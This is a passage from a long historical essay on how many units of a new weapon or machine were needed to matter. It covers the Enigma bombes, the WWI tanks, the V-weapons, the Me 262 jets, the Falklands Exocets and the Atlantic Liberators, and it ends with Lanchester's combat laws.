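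Building fewer bombs would not have saved much money. Even one bomb needed reactors or separation plants, which could then supply material for many more. By July 1945 the project had produced enough material for three bombs, including the one it tested, and almost enough for a fourth. Over four bombs, the $2 billion cost averages $500 million each. On Groves's schedule the total would have reached about 23 bombs by the end of December, lowering the average to less than $90 million, not counting the cost of running the plants until then. If Japan had still been fighting, the United States would have had about 20 more atomic bombs to use against it.

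## How many machines it took to read Enigma

The number of bombes it took to read Enigma depends on the messages and the year. The first bombe started work in March 1940 at Bletchley Park, the English country house where Britain's Government Code and Cypher School attacked foreign ciphers. It shared a space of 15 feet by 12 with a staff of three. This small start makes the bombe look like a better example than the atomic bomb of a few devices doing a great deal, but by the end of the war Britain had built 211 bombes and the US Navy another 121.

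### What a bombe did

Enigma looked like a typewriter. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard, three rotors and a reflector, then lit a lamp that showed the enciphered letter. A rotor turned at every key press, so the cipher changed with each letter. Everyone on a network set up their machines from the same printed tables of daily settings.

An army or air force operator chose three rotors from a box of five, which allowed 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 orders. A naval operator chose three from eight, which allowed 8 × 7 × 6 = 336. Each order had 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 starting positions, and there were about 151 trillion ways to connect the plugboard's ten leads.

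The search for the settings began with a *crib*, a piece of German that a codebreaker guessed was in the message. Copeland's *Enigma* gives the example of a station that reported every evening that its beacons were lit as ordered. Enigma never enciphered a letter as itself, so codebreakers could slide the crib along the enciphered message and discard any position where a letter in the crib matched the letter in the message.

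Alan Turing found a way to test rotor settings without already knowing the plugboard connections. In one of his examples, the crib implied that E became A at both the second and fifth letters of the message. Suppose the plugboard connects E to an unknown letter, x. At the second letter, the rotors turn x into some letter y, which the plugboard must connect to A. The rotors must also turn x into y at the fifth letter. Since Enigma worked equally well in reverse, feeding y into the rotors at that position must give x. If it gives any other letter, either the guess about x or the rotor setting is wrong.

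A standard bombe contained 36 sets of replica Enigma rotors, which operators wired together to match the loops in a crib. A motor drove them through all 17,576 positions, and the machine stopped at any position where a guess about the plugboard was consistent with every loop. A wrong guess is consistent with a given loop about once in 26 times. With three loops and 26 possible guesses at each position, codebreakers could expect about 17,576 × 26 / 26³ = 26 false stops for each rotor order.

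Gordon Welchman's *diagonal board*, which the second bombe had from August 1940, sharply cut the number of false stops. Plugboard leads joined letters in pairs, so if E went to K, K had to go to E. The board built this rule into the wiring. Each deduction about one letter then produced another about its partner, so wrong settings led to contradictions sooner. By Turing's estimates, a crib that linked 12 letters in three loops would give about 13 false stops over all 336 naval wheel orders with the board, compared with nearly 9,000 (26 per order) without it.

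When the bombe stopped at a possible setting, clerks tested it on a replica Enigma and worked out the remaining settings by hand. Typists then used the full settings to decode everything the network had sent that day.

### From two bombes to 211

The section that ran the British machines counted its work in jobs, and wrote up the totals at the end of the war.

| End of period | Bombes | Jobs done so far | Jobs that found the settings |
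|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2 | no figure | 178 |
| 1941 | 16 | 1,344 | 844 |
| 1942 | 49 | 5,772 | 3,685 |
| 1943 | 99 | 14,965 | 9,064 |
| 1944 | 192 | 30,267 | 17,508 |
| May 1945 | 211 in all | 36,002 | 20,414 |

(One published version of the section's report gives 78 successes for 1940, but its success rate of 98.8%, with two failures, fits only 178.)

The section claimed an overall efficiency of 97.6% because it counted only 505 jobs as missed. About 15,000 other jobs also found nothing, presumably because the crib was wrong. Only 57% of all jobs produced settings.

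The first two bombes achieved less than their fame suggests. Codebreakers read a great deal of German air force traffic in 1940, much of it by hand, using operators' careless mistakes. *The History of Hut 6*, a record by the section that attacked army and air force keys, lists regular hand breaks of the main air force network before the section's first bombe arrived. Naval messages remained almost entirely unreadable. Even with captured text as a crib, codebreakers needed a fortnight of work on the first bombe to find the naval settings for one day, 26 April 1940.

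In June 1941 Britain had five bombes, and the naval codebreakers in Hut 8 could generally use only one. They were reading that month's naval messages within an hour of receiving them, but the bombes contributed little to this, because the Royal Navy had captured the June settings from a German weather ship. The Admiralty steered convoys away from the U-boats so well that for the first 23 days of June no U-boat in the North Atlantic sighted a convoy. The navy captured July's settings from another weather ship, and Hut 8 began to find the settings for itself in August.

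Bletchley Park read Enigma on a larger scale as it gained more machines. By 1942 it was decoding about 39,000 Enigma messages a month, and by the autumn of 1943 about 84,000. Hut 6 broke 79 daily keys in one month of 1941 and 945 in one month of the summer of 1944. Hut 6 needed more machines partly because the Germans kept creating networks, each with its own settings.

Dividing each year's successes by the average number of bombes gives 74 per machine in 1941, 87 in 1942, 73 in 1943 and 58 in 1944. Output therefore grew roughly in line with the number of machines, with no sign of a threshold at which a few more machines sharply increased it.

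Idle machines did not cause the fall in 1944. Between September 1943 and December 1944, the number of standard three-rotor bombes in action rose from 62 to 128, and their monthly runs tripled to about 204,000. Hut 6's record attributes the faster work largely to better communication between sections and closer attention to delays. It also helped that Hut 8 stopped using these machines in November 1944. Successes did not keep pace with runs, which suggests the typical job had become harder.

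The staff of the bombe section grew too, from 630 people at the end of 1942, most of them *Wrens* (members of the Women's Royal Naval Service), to 1,939 at the end of the war, or about nine per machine. By then almost 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, more than 40 per bombe, not counting the radio operators elsewhere who intercepted the messages.

### The search through 336 rotor orders

In early 1943 a bombe took 16 minutes to run through one rotor order. At that speed, testing all 336 naval orders takes about 90 machine-hours, so the 16 bombes of December 1941 would have needed 5.6 hours. They would have needed one hour for an army or air force key, which had 60 orders.

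Actual searches could be faster or slower. According to Copeland, a bombe could usually test three orders at once if the crib needed no more than 12 of its replica Enigmas, which would cut the naval search to about 30 machine-hours. But operators had to change the drums and wiring between runs. *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (Erskine, 2008) gives an average of about 50 runs a day. At that rate, one bombe would have taken almost seven days to test every order, and finding the main naval settings within 24 hours might have required seven bombes.

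Hut 8 managed with fewer bombes because Turing had invented *Banburismus*, a way to eliminate most of the rotor orders by hand. Codebreakers slid one message along another from the same day and counted matching letters. Matches were more common when the rotors had been in the same positions for both messages. Codebreakers could identify the right-hand and middle rotors from the distances at which this happened. That left three to 60 orders to test, which would take one bombe between 48 minutes and 16 hours.

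Banburismus needed about 400 messages a day and a copy of the tables that German operators used to disguise their starting positions. It also needed a punched-card department, which prepared about 75,000 cards for 500 messages of average length. After the Germans changed the tables in November 1941, Hut 8 could not use it again until January. In early December Bletchley Park had to put all its bombes onto the naval settings for a single day, 30 November. Four of the 16 bombes were out of order at the time.

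Once Hut 8 had solved one day's settings, the next day's were often easy, because the German navy usually kept the same rotor order for two days. With a good crib, a bombe could find the second day's settings in under 20 minutes. By June 1943 there were about 70 three-rotor bombes, enough to test all 336 rotor orders when necessary, and Hut 8 gave up Banburismus that September. Until then, Hut 8 had used information and clerical work to make up for the machines Britain lacked.

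### The shortage of clerks and typists

On 21 October 1941 Turing, Welchman and two colleagues bypassed their superiors and wrote to the prime minister, Winston Churchill. In *Letter to Winston Churchill (1941)* (Turing, Welchman and colleagues, 2004), they say that "we have been well supplied with the 'bombes'" but that work was being held up "principally because we cannot get sufficient staff".

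The codebreakers needed surprisingly few extra people. The punched-card department had stopped its night shifts, which delayed the naval settings by at least 12 hours every day, and about 20 untrained clerks would have been enough to restart them. Some air force messages from the Middle East had gone undecoded since May because the codebreakers lacked about 20 trained typists. They were also testing the bombes' stops themselves, because the Wrens they had been expecting since July had not arrived.

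Churchill ordered his chief military assistant to give the Bletchley codebreakers all they wanted "on extreme priority". Within four weeks the head of the Secret Intelligence Service reported that Bletchley was getting its staff very rapidly, according to The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park*. Stuart Milner-Barry, who had signed and delivered the letter, later recalled that bombes began to arrive faster too.

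"Well supplied" is hard to reconcile with Erskine's view that bombes were in extremely short supply in this period. The codebreakers may have been generous, since their letter credited the supply to a superior, Commander Travis, and they wanted to make clear that they were not criticising him. But both descriptions could be accurate. Britain's 15 or so bombes also had to serve the army and air force codebreakers, so Hut 8 could not count on having enough to test every naval wheel order each day. While Banburismus was working, however, Hut 8 needed far fewer runs, and its delays came mainly from the punched-card department.

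### The fourth rotor

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor, on a network that the British called Shark. Hut 8 did not break into it until 13 December.

The new rotor had 26 positions but, as Sale explains in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, it did not turn during a message. A three-rotor bombe could therefore search for the settings by repeating its search 26 times. That would take about 2,330 machine-hours, or about 48 hours for the 49 bombes that Britain had at the end of 1942. The German navy changed its rotor order every two days, so the bombes could barely have kept up with this one network, even if every crib had been correct and they had done no army or air force work.

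Sale attributes the blackout mainly to this shortage of machines. Erskine, in *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, gives more weight to the loss of cribs, the guesses at a message's text without which "the bombes were useless." The Germans had replaced the codebook for U-boats' weather reports in January 1942, and the old book had been one of Hut 8's best sources of cribs.

The way the blackout ended supports Erskine. On 30 October, three men from a Royal Navy ship recovered the new weather book from U-559, a submarine sinking off Egypt. Two of them drowned when it went down. The book helped Hut 8 discover that U-boats sent weather reports with the fourth rotor in a neutral position, which made the machine behave like the old Enigma. One bombe could then search 60 rotor orders in about 17 hours, whereas trying every position of the fourth rotor would have taken 442 hours, or 18 days.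 The number of bombes had nearly doubled from March to December, from 26 to 49, without ending the blackout, but the existing machines were good enough once the codebreakers had cribs. If the U-boats had used the fourth rotor properly, though, the shortage of bombes would have been as serious as Sale suggests.

The Germans changed the weather book again in March 1943. Hut 8 was reading Shark again within nine days by using U-boats' short reports of convoy sightings as cribs, and it solved the keys for 90 of the next 112 days. Some solutions came a week or more late, and a few of that summer's keys took up to 26 days.

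By then the US Navy was building a faster bombe at the National Cash Register factory in Dayton, Ohio. The Navy had approved $2 million for the project in September 1942 and at first planned 336 machines, one for each rotor order. Turing visited that December and explained that hand methods made so many machines unnecessary. The Navy reduced the order to 96 but eventually built 121.

An American bombe could test one rotor order, with all 26 positions of the fourth rotor, in about 20 minutes. The full search took 112 machine-hours, compared with 2,330 on the older British bombes, so each American machine did the work of about 21 British ones. The first two began trials in May 1943. From September, codebreakers generally solved Shark within 24 hours, and by mid-November 50 machines were in operation, enough to do the full search in a little over two hours.

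About 600 women from the Navy's wartime reserve helped to build these machines, along with 100 Navy men and a large civilian workforce, and about 3,000 people operated them. The Navy soon had spare bombe capacity, and over about six months to April 1944 it spent some 45% of its bombe time on army and air force problems for the British.

### How much the intelligence shortened the war

Harry Hinsley, who worked in naval intelligence at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, thought the codebreakers might have shortened the war in Europe by about two years. Copeland quotes his argument that if Bletchley Park had not kept the U-boats from dominating the Atlantic, the Allies might have had to delay the Normandy landings from 1944 to 1946.

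Erskine agrees that naval decrypts helped to shorten the war but says nobody can tell precisely by how much. He thinks that without the books from U-559, the Allies would not have won control of the Atlantic until the second half of 1943 at the earliest, and probably would not have invaded until 1945. The U-boats would still have lost eventually, but many more people would have died. He thinks the break into Shark probably helped to save 500,000 to 750,000 tons of shipping in December 1942 and January 1943 alone. But he calls one estimate of 1.5 to 2 million tons saved in the second half of 1941 "over-simplistic".

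Hinsley and Erskine disagree less than their dates suggest, because Hinsley assumes Bletchley achieved nothing against the U-boats, while Erskine assumes only that it never broke Shark. Both also estimate a delay to the invasion rather than to Germany's defeat. The war might have ended before a postponed invasion took place, since the Soviet army was advancing from the east and the United States had atomic bombs from the summer of 1945.

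The Allies went more than ten months without the Atlantic U-boats' messages during the blackout of 1942 and were not defeated. This is a poor test of how much reading Enigma mattered, because too much else changed at the same time. Many U-boats had moved to the American coast, where merchant ships sailed without convoys until May, so the Admiralty had less to reroute. The Germans were also reading some of the Allies' convoy messages, and in 1943 long-range aircraft became important in the Atlantic. The evidence fits much better with Enigma intelligence having hastened victory than with its having been sufficient alone.

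### Reuse, shared settings and secrecy

A bombe has a very high k in the formula for the number of units because operators could rewire it for one job after another. The first bombe was out of action for only 42 hours in its first 14 months. Over the war, the British machines averaged about 97 successful jobs each.

Each success could also let codebreakers read many messages, because everyone on a network used the same settings. The 84,000 messages read each month in autumn 1943 work out to roughly 900 a month for each British bombe, although hand methods and the first American machines contributed to the total.

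All this depended on the Germans continuing to use Enigma in much the same way. Poland's codebreakers had already seen how quickly a change could raise the number of machines needed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Solving the Enigma* recounts that they worked out the wiring of the rotors in the early 1930s, using documents that a German traitor sold to French intelligence. In November 1938 they had six machines, one for each possible rotor order, which could find the settings in about two hours. A month later the Germans issued two more rotors, which raised the number of possible orders from six to 60. Poland would have needed another 54 machines and could not afford them.

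The Polish machines also relied on German operators enciphering each message's starting position twice, which the army and air force stopped doing in May 1940. Turing had designed the bombe to work from guessed text instead, after his colleague Dilly Knox warned that the double encipherment might end at any moment.

The Germans kept adding precautions during the war. In 1942 the army began changing its rotor order three times a day, and in early 1944 the main air force network started using a reflector that operators could rewire. These changes help explain why Bletchley Park wanted so many more machines than the 16 it had in 1941. But the Germans never learned how much the Allies were reading, so they never gave up Enigma.

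The secret was sometimes at risk. In April 1940 the Royal Navy captured a German trawler carrying Enigma papers, but someone looted the ship before intelligence officers could search it properly, and most of the sailors at the fleet's base in Scapa Flow heard about the capture.

The bombes were vulnerable while there were so few. In 1940 both stood in one wooden hut, where a single bomb could have destroyed them. Bletchley Park began to spread them among other sites in 1941. When a V-1 flying bomb landed about 120 yards from the bombes at Stanmore in December 1944, a blast wall protected them, and most of the country's other bombes were elsewhere.

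## New weapons that came in too small a number

Britain could go on adding bombes for five years because Germany never found out about them. On a battlefield, the enemy sees the first few of a new weapon, may capture one, and can start work on a countermeasure while the factories are still making the next hundred. People often say that new weapons, from the first tanks to the German jets and rockets of 1944, disappointed because too few arrived before the enemy could respond. Larger numbers would have made a real difference in some of these cases, but in others the weapons were plentiful enough and lacked fuel, crews, accuracy or time.

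### The first tanks, 1916

The British army first used tanks on 15 September 1916 at Flers-Courcelette, in the last major offensive of the Battle of the Somme. It had set aside 49 for the attack, according to The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers*. Only 32 reached the start line, because the others had broken down or got stuck, and 18 went into action. They moved ahead of the infantry in groups of two or three to open holes in the defences and destroy machine-gun posts. The British took the village of Flers and advanced more than a mile in places, but they did not break through.

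Colonel Ernest Swinton, one of the tank's originators, had warned against an attack of this size seven months earlier. In a secret paper, *Printed notes on the use of tanks, Feb 1916*, Swinton (1916) argued that the tank's best chance lay in surprise and that no later attack would have the same opportunity as the first. He therefore advised against using tanks in "driblets" as the factories delivered them. *Notes on Tactics for Tanks* (Western Front Association, 1916), from that June, gives the same advice. Under its plan, tanks would advance 150 to 200 yards apart on a 12-mile front, which would have required 105 to 140 tanks.

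According to *General Tank*, a 1932 newspaper report on Swinton's history of the weapon, he was still complaining that the staff had given away the secret by using 32 tanks in a "petty operation".

Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander-in-chief, went ahead because he was convinced that a breakthrough was imminent and autumn was approaching, according to The Tank Museum's *The First Tanks*. Winston Churchill, an early supporter of the tank, wanted to wait until there were about a thousand, according to a journalist quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Tank Development*. British factories finished 150 tanks in 1916 and about 1,100 in 1917, so that would have meant waiting until roughly the autumn of 1917. The crews would then have fought their first battle, with everything staked on it, in machines that nobody had tried in combat. Ventham (2016) points out in *The evolution of British tactical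 and operational tank doctrine and training* that commanders in September 1916 had no combat experience with tanks on which to base their tactics. Within days of Flers, Haig asked for a thousand more tanks.

More machines would also have helped less than Swinton hoped. If all 150 of the first model had gone to the Somme and failed at the same rate, about 55 would have got into action. *Tanks in the Great War 1914-1918*, a history by the tank officer J. F. C. Fuller, puts that model's range in action at about 12 miles and its crew's endurance at 8 to 12 hours. It often got stuck on shelled, rain-softened ground. A hundred more would have opened a wider gap in the German line, but they could not have gone far beyond it.

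### Cambrai and Amiens

The British army launched its mass tank attack at Cambrai on 20 November 1917. It used 476 tanks, 378 of them for fighting and the rest for supply and other support work. The ground was firm, and the guns opened fire only as the attack began, without the days of bombardment that usually warned the Germans. The British advanced as much as five miles in one day.

By that evening 179 tanks were out of action. German fire had stopped 65 of them, 71 had broken down and 43 had got stuck. About half of the fighting tanks remained, with exhausted crews, and the army had few fresh infantry to follow them. On 30 November the Germans counter-attacked without tanks and recovered most of the ground.

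At Amiens, in August 1918, the British had a better tank, which needed only one man to steer it instead of four. They started with slightly more fighting tanks than at Cambrai and used them up within five days.

| Date in August 1918 | Tanks in action |
|---|---|
| 8 | 415 |
| 9 | 145 |
| 10 | 85 |
| 11 | 38 |
| 12 | 6 |

The front moved forward about eight miles on the first day, which the German commander Erich Ludendorff called the black day of the German army. More than 2,000 guns, a large air force and some of the best infantry in the British armies supported the tanks. After that the advance slowed. Haig broke off the battle and attacked elsewhere, and he repeated this pattern until the armistice in November.

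A tank in 1918 could fight for a day or two before it needed repair. To put 415 into action again on 9 August, the army would have needed another 270 in reserve, more than two months' output at the 1918 rate. The number of tanks did limit what they could do at Amiens, but the shortage appeared on the second day. A larger fleet would have eased it, and so would tanks that broke down half as often.

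### What Flers gave away

The Germans had 14 months between Flers and Cambrai to prepare for tanks, and they used the time poorly. They widened some trenches and issued armour-piercing bullets, but by late 1917 British tanks had thicker armour. Field guns firing straight at the tanks worked much better. At Flesquières, on the first day of Cambrai, gunners from a division that had practised against moving targets knocked out many tanks. But the German high command gave anti-tank weapons a low priority, and German factories built only about 20 tanks during the war.

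The Germans had known for a year that tanks existed, but the attack at Cambrai still surprised them because they did not know that several hundred tanks were waiting opposite that part of the line. Swinton had focused on keeping the invention secret, but the army could achieve surprise again as long as it hid the time and place of the attack.

He was right about the general danger, which depends on whether the opponent can find a counter before the factories deliver the decisive quantity. Suppose a builder makes 50 units a month and needs 400 at once. If it saves them all, it can attack after eight months. Using the first 50 immediately delays the attack to nine months and gives the opponent eight months' notice. That notice helps little if the counter takes two years to produce, but if it takes ten weeks, the attack may fail completely.

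Britain took about ten weeks to mount an effective defence against the V-1, a pilotless flying bomb. Neufeld (2020) writes in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"* that the first V-1s fell on London on 13 June 1944 and caused such alarm that Churchill tried to talk Allied leaders into dropping poison gas on German cities. By the end of August, British commanders had reorganised their anti-aircraft defences, which were shooting down most of the bombs, and Allied troops had overrun the launching sites in northern France. The Germans used the V-1 in large numbers, launching about 22,000, but a slow start would have been even worse for Germany. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that German factories never made more than about 3,000 a month, though the plan was for 6,000 and then 9,000.

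### The V-2 rocket

The British learned a good deal about the V-2, a ballistic missile, before Germany fired any at them. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of Britain's defence, describes how Polish agents collected fragments from a German test range, and how one of their leaders cycled about 200 miles to bring some of the fragments to an Allied aircraft. In June 1944 a stray test rocket came down in Sweden, and British engineers pieced it together. By 10 August the head of the investigation had estimated that the rocket weighed about 12 tons and its warhead about one ton.

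Despite all this warning, there was no defence against the rocket. It arrived faster than sound, and crews launched it from small sites that were almost impossible to see in high-altitude photographs. Anti-aircraft officers proposed firing about 150 shells into the path of each rocket. They estimated one chance in 50 of success, but one scientist put it at one in 100 and another at one in 1,000, and nobody tried the plan.

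The campaign ran from 8 September 1944 to late March 1945. The Germans fired about 3,000 rockets, more of them at Belgium than at England. They could not fire faster because rockets and fuel reached the launching units too slowly. Many rockets corroded in storage, so the Germans scrapped about 500 that had piled up in depots and began sending new ones by train straight from the factory to the front. Collier doubts that this improvised system could have supplied a much heavier attack.

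A much heavier attack would probably have failed too. The 3,000 V-2 rockets carried a ton of explosive each, or about 3,000 tons in total. British bombers aimed nearly that much at nine suspected rocket depots on 31 August and 1 September 1944, when the German rocket troops were already leaving the area. The V-2 total was about 0.1% of the 2.7 million tons that the Allies dropped in the air war over Europe.

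| | V-2 campaign | Dresden, February 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Nearly seven months | One night, plus American raids that followed |
| Means of delivery | About 3,000 rockets | Nearly 800 British bombers on the night |
| Weight | About 3,000 tons | About 2,600 tons on the night |
| Deaths | About 5,000 | About 25,000 in all the raids |

The figure of 5,000 comes from the National WWII Museum's interview with Neufeld, *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019). He adds that at least 10,000 prisoners died in the programme that developed and built the rocket, twice as many as died in its attacks.

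In Britain, 1,115 V-2 rockets came down on land or close offshore and killed about 2,700 people, an average of 2.4 per rocket. One of them killed 160 people when it hit a crowded building in New Cross Road in London. German bombing had killed about 43,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941, and the government did not yield. To kill as many people at 2.4 deaths per rocket, Germany would have needed almost 18,000 rockets to reach Britain, 16 times as many as did. Londoners feared the V-2 less than they had feared the V-1, perhaps because they could not see or hear it coming. In January 1945, 10,000 people a week were moving back to the city.

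The V-2 needed a better warhead or better aim. It could hit only city-sized targets, so against a bridge, a port crane or a headquarters, p in the formula N = T / (p × k) was close to zero, and Germany could not have built the number of rockets required. Neufeld concludes that the V-2 came too early rather than too late, because the guidance systems and nuclear warheads that would make such missiles important did not yet exist.

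The V-2 was also very expensive, costing at least ten times as much as a V-1. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, repeats an estimate by the Survey that German production of V-weapons in 1944 and 1945 cost as much as 24,000 fighters. This is a fair measure of cost, but it exaggerates what Germany gave up, because the air force could not have flown 24,000 more fighters.

### Jets without fuel and submarines without time

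The German air force received 39,807 aircraft in 1944 while it was running out of fuel and trained pilots. The Me 262, the first jet fighter to see combat, suffered from both shortages. According to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Messerschmitt Me 262A Schwalbe*, factories built more than 1,400, but fewer than 300 fought. Most never reached a combat unit because bombing had wrecked the railways and roads, and many that did had no fuel, spare parts or trained pilots. Allied bombers destroyed hundreds on the ground. Towards the end of the war, according to Defense Media Network's *The Messerschmitt Me 262 Jet Fighter*, ground crews used horses to tow jets to the runway to save fuel, and many airframes lacked engines.

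On 18 March 1945, in one of their largest attacks, 37 Me 262s met an American force of 1,221 bombers and 632 fighters. They shot down 12 bombers and a fighter and lost three jets. The exchange strongly favored the Germans, but the Americans lost only about 1% of their bombers. In October 1943 the Americans had stopped sending unescorted bombers deep into Germany after losing 60 out of 291, or about 20%, over Schweinfurt. At the March 1945 rate of bombers shot down per jet, the Germans would have needed about 750 jets in the air at once to inflict 20% losses on that day's force.

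That is a rough extrapolation from one battle, and the Americans would have sent more escorts. But it suggests that numbers did matter for the Me 262, and that Germany had built enough of the jets but needed to have 750 ready to fly on the same day. If a bigger factory had built more, the Allies would have bombed most of the extra jets on the ground.

Whether an earlier start would have solved the problem depends mainly on the engines. According to Air Force Magazine, the Me 262 could have entered service in spring 1943 if Germany had done the necessary engine research. Neufeld is more sceptical, because jet engines were so new that mechanics had to overhaul them after a few hours of flight. American pilots also learned to catch the jets coming in to land. This tactic depended on Allied control of the air, which was much weaker in early 1943, so an earlier Me 262 might have survived better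 even with the same bad engines.

The Type XXI submarine is a purer case of running out of time. Its large batteries let it travel underwater at about 17 knots, faster than some of the ships that hunted submarines. To save time, inland firms built the hull in sections, which the shipyards then joined. According to Weapons and Warfare, some sections weighed 150 tons, too much for the railways, so they had to travel by river and canal. Admiral Dönitz, the navy's commander, expected 152 boats by the end of October 1944, but the yards had finished only 118 by the end of the war.

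Germany's 118 new submarines were about as many as the older ones it had at sea in May 1943, when its Atlantic campaign was at its height. But every new boat needed months of repairs, trials and crew training, in waters that Allied aircraft had mined. When the war ended, only U-2511 was fully ready for operations, according to *Getting ready*, a page on the history site uboat.net. Some accounts add U-3008. U-2511 left Norway on 30 April 1945 and U-3008 sailed three days later, but neither sank a ship.

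### Five Exocets

Argentina ran out of air-launched missiles in the Falklands War of 1982. When Argentina seized the islands in April, France had delivered five Super Étendard aircraft and five of the Exocet missiles they carried. An embargo then stopped further deliveries. The missile flew just above the sea and steered itself towards a ship by radar.

On 4 May Argentine navy pilots fired two air-launched missiles. One hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield, killing 20 people, and the ship later sank. The pilots fired two more on 25 May and sank the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship carrying supplies and helicopters. The British lost three of the four heavy Chinook helicopters they had brought, so many troops had to cross East Falkland on foot. On 30 May Argentina fired its last air-launched missile in an attack aimed at a British aircraft carrier and hit nothing. Its forces on the islands surrendered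 on 14 June.

Argentina's missiles worked, its pilots were ready, and two successes from five shots is a good rate. The British fleet's fighters flew from only two carriers, so losing one or both could have changed the war. Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, thought that losing one could put the whole operation in doubt. If, for illustration, each missile had a one-in-ten chance of disabling a carrier, five missiles gave Argentina a 41% chance of at least one success, and twenty would have given it an 88% chance.

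The missile was not secret, because British warships carried an earlier version of it. Even so, the first attack made later ones harder. Sheffield's crew had fired no chaff, the clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. After losing the ship, the British used chaff more readily and kept their carriers further east. When missiles approached on 25 May, the warships fired chaff, but the Atlantic Conveyor had none. A larger stock of missiles would therefore have been most valuable at the start, in several attacks within a day or two, before the fleet adapted.

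Britain also worked to keep Argentina's stock of Exocets small. It pressed France to hold back missiles ordered by Peru, which might have passed them to Argentina, and its intelligence service tried to block other purchases. Argentina could not make the missiles itself, so it had only the small first batch for the ten weeks of the war.

### The Liberators over the Atlantic

A few dozen aircraft had a much larger effect in the Atlantic in 1943. Until that spring, aircraft from Canada, Iceland and Northern Ireland could rarely reach a stretch of ocean south of Greenland, several hundred miles across, where German U-boats gathered to attack convoys. The best aircraft for covering this gap was what the British called the "very long range" version of the American B-24 Liberator bomber, which had extra fuel tanks and less armour. Through most of 1942 a single squadron flew a handful of them. About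 20 were available at the end of March 1943 and about 40 by the middle of April.

U-boats sank 108 ships in March and 20 in June. Germany lost 41 U-boats in May, and on 24 May Dönitz withdrew the rest from the main convoy routes in the North Atlantic.

The Liberators could protect convoys while sinking very few submarines. The U-boats of 1943 made long journeys on the surface, where they could outrun a convoy. Once an aircraft forced them to dive, they slowed to a few knots and soon fell behind. On 8 December 1942 two Liberators, one relieving the other, sighted 13 U-boats around a convoy and attacked 11. Most of the U-boats survived, but the convoy lost only two ships. One aircraft could drive off several submarines in a day and do it again later in the week, so its k was very high.

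The area to cover was also small, because only a few convoys were in the gap at once. If an aircraft could stay with a convoy for four hours and fly every third day, keeping one overhead through 16 hours of daylight would take four flights a day, or 12 aircraft. By this estimate, 40 Liberators could guard three convoys continuously, and more if commanders sent them only where U-boats were close. Decrypted Enigma messages helped commanders decide where to send them. A 41st aircraft would have added much less protection than each of the first dozen.

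The Liberators helped win the battle alongside small aircraft carriers, extra groups of escort ships and better radar, all of which the Allies brought in during the same months. Historians can fairly call the Liberators necessary, at least for a victory as early as May, but no one can test how long the Allies would have taken to win without them.

The few dozen aircraft used to close the mid-Atlantic air gap came from one of the largest production runs in aviation. American factories built more than 18,000 Liberators during the war. The gap stayed open through 1942 because air force commanders wanted the planes for bombing and for the Pacific. Closing it mostly required a decision to release a few and a workshop to modify them, since bases, fuel, trained crews and depth charges were already there. The Me 262 had none of these advantages, although Germany built about 35 times as many of the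 jets as there were very-long-range Liberators in mid-April 1943.

The Germans had seen Liberators over the convoys since 1941, but few enough to ignore. Nothing they tried in 1943 worked for long. Dönitz gave his boats more anti-aircraft guns and ordered them to fight on the surface, which led to heavy losses. They needed a submarine that could travel fast without surfacing. Germany decided to mass-produce one, the Type XXI, in the summer of 1943, but its first patrol began eight days before Germany surrendered.

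## Whether better weapons reduce the number needed

Forty Liberators could guard several convoys partly because the U-boats seldom shot one down. In most battles the enemy destroys units too, so a small force shrinks as it fights, and it may shrink faster than a large one. The formula N = T / (p × k) does not account for these losses. During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two simple laws for such battles. Better weapons are a good substitute for more weapons under one law but a poor substitute under the other.

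### Lanchester's two laws

If every unit can fire on every enemy, a force of 100 can match a force of 1,000 only if each of its units is 100 times as effective as each opponent. Suppose each unit of the large force destroys r enemies an hour, and each unit of the small force destroys g. In the first hour, the large force destroys 1,000r of its 100 opponents, a share of 10r, and the small force destroys 100g of its 1,000 opponents, a share of 0.1g. The two sides are evenly matched if they lose the same share of their strength, so 0.1g = 10r, and g = 100r.

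Numbers help the large force twice here, because it fires ten times as many shots and has ten times as many units to lose. For forces of any size, G and R, the same reasoning gives

g × G² = r × R²

This is the square law, in which a side's strength equals the effectiveness of its units times the square of their number. The difference between the two sides' strengths stays constant during the battle, so the law also gives the number of survivors. If the 100 units are 50 times as effective, their strength is 50 × 100² = 500,000 against 1,000² = 1,000,000. All 100 are lost and √500,000, or about 707, of their opponents survive, so the 100 units destroy fewer than three enemies each on average.

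If the units instead fight one against one while the rest wait their turn, each of the 100 must destroy ten opponents on average before it falls, so ten times the effectiveness is enough. This is the linear law, g × G = r × R. Lanchester associated it with hand-to-hand fighting, but it also covers artillery firing blindly into an area, because a larger force has more targets for each shell to hit and so loses one of its two advantages.

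*A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that a small increase in numbers can make up for poor fighting ability under Lanchester's square law but not under his linear law. A force facing an enemy whose units are twice as effective needs 41% more units to match it under the square law and 100% more under the linear law.

A smaller, better force should therefore try to avoid fighting the whole enemy force at once. In an example from *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005), worked out here for 1,000 units facing 2,000, the smaller force is three times as effective. If everyone fights at once, the larger force wins and has 1,000 units left. If the smaller force can fight its opponents in two groups of 1,000, one after the other, it wins with 577 left. Splitting an enemy into ten groups cuts its strength to a tenth, so 100 units that could do this to 1,000 would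 need to be only ten times as effective.

### How well the laws fit real battles

The square law holds exactly only if every unit can always reach a target, switches to a new one as soon as it destroys the last, and never hides or withdraws. MacKay describes these conditions as "constant tactically-blind slaughter", and few battles meet them.

The closest match is the American invasion of Iwo Jima in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a re-analysis in which the square law accounts for 99% of the variation in the data. This is weaker evidence for the square law than it seems, because the linear law accounts for 90% and a logarithmic law for 94%. The data are daily records of American strength over 36 days, which form a smooth curve that several different laws can fit fairly well. The basic laws fail at Kursk, where analysts have figures for both armies. *The Wiener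 Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the gap between such models and the recorded outcomes of particular battles to chance.

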